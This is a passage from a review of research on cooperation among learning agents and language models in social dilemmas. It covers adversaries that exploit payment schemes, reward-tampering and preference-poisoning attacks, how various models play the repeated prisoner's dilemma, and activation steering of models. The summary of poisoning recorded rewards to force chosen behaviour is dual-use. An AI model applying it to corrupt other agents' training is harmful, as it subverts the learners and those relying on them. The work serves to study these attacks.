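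- It could pay the others a large fixed bonus whatever they did.
- It could refuse to take part in the task.
- It could learn to minimise its reward instead of maximising it.

For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Nikkhoo and colleagues reported only the first method. With LOLA's reward table and one round of memory, the adversary reached the highest reward available, which a player gets by defecting against a cooperator. This can work because a player facing a defector gets −3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, so a bonus of just over 1 point makes cooperation the better choice. The adversary ignores any bonus its victim offers for cooperating in return.

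The victim's real loss depends on whether the bonus has any value outside training. If it does, the adversary compensates the victim for cooperating, on terms the victim accepts. If the bonus is only a number in the learning rule, the victim has learned to accept a game reward of −3 and gets nothing in return. The second case is possible in LIO because it doesn't subtract the bonuses an agent gives from that agent's game reward.

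The researchers tested all four methods in Escape Room, where some robots must take a small penalty to pull a lever so that others can leave through a door. Ignoring payments helped here. Two robots found the best joint outcome after about 12,500 training episodes instead of 20,000, probably because one of them settled more quickly on leaving through the door.

The other methods did more damage. A fixed bonus of 50 points, five times the reward for escaping, sharply reduced the success rate. In an exact calculation, adding the same amount to every reward would not change which move is better, so the harm probably came from the bonus obscuring smaller differences in the robots' estimates. When the adversary refused to take part, success fell to zero if the task needed every robot, but a group of four that needed only two at the lever could succeed without it.

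Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest giving robots spare capacity, having them explore independently of the payments, or routing payments through a central unit. A central unit could block obvious abuse, but whoever controlled it would have the same power as Baumann and colleagues' planner. That planner's learning rule works for any goal, including one that harms the players.

### Tampering with the rewards of several learners

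An adversary that can alter the rewards doesn't need to play the game. *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (2021) proposes that adversaries could target the inequalities that define a social dilemma, for instance by making agents expect others to defect. In our table, adding 1 point to the reward for exploiting a cooperator would raise T from 5 to 6. Tit-for-tat could then no longer sustain cooperation at any discount factor below 1. Grim trigger still could, but the minimum discount factor it requires would rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

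A more general attack makes the attacker's chosen behaviour an agent's best response, whatever the other agents do. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes how Wu and colleagues did this for agents that learn from a stored dataset. The attacker edits the recorded rewards before training, using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the smallest change that works. In a single round of our game, defection is already the best move, but an attacker could make cooperation the best move by cutting T by just over 2 points and raising S by just over 1.

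An attacker who changes the rewards needs to know less about the learners than one who steers them only through its own moves. If the new rewards make one behaviour best whatever the other players do, any learner that reliably finds its best response will adopt that behaviour, so the details of the learning rule matter little. However, the attacker needs access to the rewards, and changing them may not achieve everything it wants. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites work on the limits of attacks that alter only rewards or only actions, and on attacks on multi-agent learning that can alter both.

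## How language models play the repeated dilemma

Most of the agents in earlier sections started with no knowledge of the game and learned it from their rewards. A language model's training data, however, usually includes text about the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat. In an ordinary test, the model's weights stay fixed, unlike in the shaping and moral-reward experiments described earlier, so it can adapt only through the record of past rounds in its prompt.

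### From a prompt to four probabilities

Researchers describe the game in words and send the description to the model before every round. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) turned each cell of the reward table into a sentence, stated that there would be ten rounds, listed both players' earlier moves and points, and asked for the next move. According to the 2023 preprint, the moves had the neutral names F and J to make it harder for the model to repeat text about the famous game, and the model always gave its most probable answer.

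In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) called the moves C and D, told the model the chance that each round would be the last, and asked it to write out its reasons before moving.

They then estimated the four memory-one probabilities by counting. If a model cooperated after 31 of 200 rounds that ended in CD, its estimated probability of cooperating after CD is 0.155. The estimate is less reliable for rare outcomes, and two cooperative players may hardly ever produce a CD or a DD. The count also averages over all the opponents, although the model can see up to 20 earlier moves and may treat a habitual defector differently from a partner that defected once. The four probabilities therefore describe a model's play against one particular set of opponents.

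In a second method, often used by economists who study people, researchers list a few candidate strategies, assume that players occasionally depart from their strategy by mistake, and calculate which mixture of strategies makes the observed moves most likely. A third method requires no estimation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write a complete strategy in plain language, which is then turned into a computer program.

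### GPT-4 after a single defection

Akata and colleagues tested five models, all now old, using payoffs of T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. The models played each other and three simple programs. The table shows how often four of the models defected against those programs.

| Model | Always cooperates | Always defects | Defects once, then cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude 2 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
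| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4's row is what grim trigger would produce, and Akata and colleagues call this play unforgiving.

The test can't quite show that, because the third program cooperates from the second round on, no matter what GPT-4 does. GPT-4 earned 90 points against it, and would have earned 72 by forgiving. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what this program would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns 95. Yet GPT-4 never defected against the unconditional cooperator, even in the last round, so it wasn't consistently maximising its points either.

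GPT-4 started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. It did not adjust to the final round or to different chances of the game continuing, both of which matter a great deal in theory and to people. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-3.5 from an early version of Kasberger and colleagues' study, in which two copies of the model cooperated at high rates, largely regardless of the discount factor and the reward for mutual cooperation.

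### When the game is likely to end soon

Payne and Alloui-Cros mainly varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Each of their core tournaments started with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, which all played one another for rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The tournaments had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase got more copies in the next. The table shows the results for the newer pair of models.

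| Model | Chance of ending | Cooperation rate | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 88% | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 87% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 96% | 1.00 | 0.17 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 85% | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 77% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
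| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 2% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These chances of ending correspond to discount factors of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. With these rewards, the first two are above the thresholds for grim trigger, risk dominance and tit-for-tat, and the third is below all of them. Gemini's play fits this well, since its cooperation fell modestly from the first to the second and sharply at the third. GPT-4o mini cooperated most at 0.25, where no strategy can sustain cooperation. It had no places left in that tournament by the third phase, while Gemini grew from two of the 24 places to 16.

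The older models from the same two companies differed in the same direction. When the chance of a match ending after each round rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%. This makes a lasting difference between the model families more plausible, but each tournament ran only once. The bottom row also provides limited information because matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average and Gemini almost always defected, so it can rarely have reached mutual cooperation (CC).

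A last tournament added Claude 3 Haiku. Four copies of each of the three models played each other, a random player and a program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. The final column below gives each row's long-run average as a memory-one strategy playing a copy of itself, calculated by the matrix method described earlier.

| Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Average against itself |
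|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 2.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.30 |

Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o mini almost always continue mutual cooperation, but they differ in how they recover once it breaks down. Because of how Gemini recovers, two copies of it playing each other would lose about a fifth of their payoff in a very long game, but only a little in matches of about ten rounds. Gemini in fact finished with six copies, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

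GPT-4o mini's chance of cooperating after CD was 0.16 in the first table and is 0.47 here, although the prompt and the chance of the game ending were the same. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that models, or at least Gemini, cooperate more when they notice that their opponents aren't simple automatons. The change could also come from averaging over a different mix of partners. This tournament had more partners that usually cooperated, and a defection by one of them is easier to forgive than one by a program that has defected all along.

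### Models tested in 2026

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It compares older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with newer ones that can reason at length before answering (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20 rounds against a scripted partner that used either an extortionate or a generous zero-determinant strategy. The researchers also told the model whether the partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none, and showed it a picture of the partner's face after each round.

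Each model in the older group played 702 games. Cooperation averaged 74.4% with generous partners. The paper gives 33.4% for extortionate partners, but this must be a misprint, since it is also the figure for partners with a bad reputation and the other averages imply 26% at most. With either figure, these models resisted extortion much as the students did in Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski's experiment, whereas a learner that maximised its own payoff would have given in. GPT-4o also gave nearly as much weight to its partner's reputation as to what its partner did, so anyone able to supply a false reputation could have exploited it.

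The newer models relied mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation, and facial expressions mattered only sometimes. The models differed most at the end of the game, where play ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection in the last round. An opponent that knows which model it faces can exploit these differences, for example by defecting in the last round against a model that never does.

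Anwar and Georgalos studied GPT-5.2 playing against people in games with an 80% chance of continuing after each round. It opened with cooperation in at least 89% of games and rarely defected first. Their mixture method classified between 47% and 90% of its play as tit-for-tat, depending on whether and when the players could chat. Where the share was 47%, another 43% was classified as grim trigger, but this split is uncertain because there were few defections to distinguish the two strategies by. After a defection, GPT-5.2 punished for longer than people do.

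Smaller open models seem less responsive. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several of these models with people, who cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Changing partners removes most of the reason to build up cooperation. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%. A researcher who used these models as stand-ins for human participants would miss the main effect, which is that people cooperate much less when partners change.

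These are the most recent results available, but the companies have since released stronger models. GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 played differently from one another, so the newer models may play differently too.

### Recall, reasoning and wording

A model could cooperate and retaliate sensibly because it has worked out the incentives, or because it has read that tit-for-tat does well. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recalling known strategies would be of limited use in their tournaments, since the opponents included other language models and the matches ended at random. This isn't a strong argument, because a model can apply tit-for-tat to any opponent without working out the incentives.

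The models' written reasons are more revealing. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, the researchers sampled Gemini's explanations and found only one in which it mentioned the horizon and then cooperated. In that explanation, Gemini miscalculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33 and cited tit-for-tat's record of success. The mistake suggests that the calculation influenced its move, and the citation suggests that recall did too. GPT-4o mini could state the 75% chance correctly and then cooperate to build trust for later rounds, even though the match would probably end before them.

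Payne and Alloui-Cros believe that the models' written reasons produce their decisions. As evidence, they report that OpenAI's models retaliated after 76.2% of defections when their explanations discussed the opponent's thinking, and never when they didn't. But the same model wrote the explanation and the move in a single response, so the two could agree without the first causing the second. A better test would be to edit the explanation and see whether the move changes.

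De Melo and colleagues also used the harmony game to detect pattern matching. It looks like the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does, so a model that understands the rewards should cooperate every time, even with a partner who has a bad reputation. The older models did not do so reliably, but the newer ones almost always did. This is fairly good evidence that the newer models respond to the reward table itself. It doesn't show that reasoning at length made the difference, because the two groups also differ in size, training data and safety training.

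Changes in wording had a limited effect on GPT-4. Akata and colleagues changed the letters for the moves, reversed the order of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and added cover stories. Joint cooperation with the program that defects once stayed at or below 10% in all but two of the combinations of letters and units, both of which used coins. Wording can matter more for smaller models, as Tennant and colleagues found when they swapped the action labels in their moral-training experiment.

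A language model can play differently from game to game even when the prompt stays the same. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025), Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, played up to 50 rounds against random opponents, with a small amount of randomness in its answers. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model defected in about 20% of rounds in some games and about 80% in others, a difference that an average across games would hide.

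### Steering a model from the inside

Chojnacki's main experiment changed a model's play without changing its prompt or weights. It used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of directions, called features. Many features each respond to one recognisable concept. Steering replaces the activity x at some layer with x + ωd, where d is a feature's direction. A positive ω strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

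The prompt presented the dilemma as a choice between two investments, "project green" (cooperating) and "project blue" (defecting). It was adapted from one that Phelps and Russell (2025) used to study whether instructions could make GPT-3.5 more altruistic or more selfish. Chojnacki measured the model's probability of defecting in the fourth round after each of the 64 possible three-round histories. The table gives averages over all 64.

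| Feature | Model | No steering | Feature strengthened | Feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Gemma 2B | 55% | 22% | 69% |
| Trust | Gemma 2B | 55% | 47% | 50% |
| The word "green" | Gemma 2B | 55% | 23% | 95% |
| Environment | Gemma 2 2B | 55% | 34% | 84% |
| Good or bad faith | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 47% | 75% |

The paper's main result is that defection is 28 percentage points lower when the good-faith feature is strengthened than when it is suppressed. Compared with the unsteered model, strengthening the feature lowers defection by about 23 points. However, the paper's appendix swaps the results for strengthening and suppressing the feature, so that strengthening it increases defection. We can't tell from the feature's name which version is right, because the feature responds to mentions of both good faith and bad faith.

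It is also unclear how far these features work through their meaning. The feature for the word "green" had one of the largest effects, which is unsurprising because "green" was the cooperative answer. The environment feature, whose effect Chojnacki found unexpected, may work the same way, since environmental projects are often called green. Swapping the colours so that "green" meant defection would show whether the environment feature promotes cooperation or only the word "green". The trust feature had almost no effect, although trust ought to matter in this game.

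The averages don't show how the model responds to each outcome, so steering may have made it better at reciprocating or merely easier to exploit. No opponent reacted to the steered moves, so the experiment can't show whether steering would have raised anyone's payoff.

### People playing against programs

People often cooperate less with a machine than with another person, which psychologists call the machine penalty. In two classic economic games, participants in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, but participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2021 study in which people expected an artificial partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. The penalty may therefore have causes other than distrust.

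Conversation may remove the penalty. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people each play seven repeated games against either GPT-5.2 or another participant, and told them which they were playing. The rewards were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. The table shows how often both players cooperated.

| Partner | Chat | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 81% |
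| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 83% |
| Another participant | Before every round | 69% |

Without chat, an estimated 40% of participants always defected, although GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in nearly every game. This lowered their scores, since against a tit-for-tat partner steady defection earns an average of 105 points per game and steady cooperation earns 150. Participants partly learned this, and joint cooperation rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. With a single conversation before the game, joint cooperation exceeded 52% from the start and unconditional defection almost disappeared.

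With chat before every round, people also played differently depending on the partner. Tit-for-tat was their most common strategy against another person, at 40%, but nobody seemed to use it against GPT-5.2. Their most common strategy against GPT-5.2 was to cooperate unconditionally. High cooperation makes these estimates uncertain too. GPT-5.2 rarely took advantage of unconditional cooperation, but a program trained to exploit its partners could.

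No group of people played each other without chat, so the experiment can't show that there was a penalty for chat to remove. Both chat groups with GPT-5.2 took part in Lancaster and the other two groups in Birmingham, so the comparisons could partly reflect differences between the students. Anwar and Georgalos consider this unlikely because the two universities recruit similar participants.

An agent's behavior also affects how much people cooperate with it. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people met agents with a selfish, a cooperative or a fair persona. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, even though they occasionally broke promises made before the game. We would expect the purely cooperative agents to fall short if some people cooperate less with machines because they think they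 can exploit them safely.
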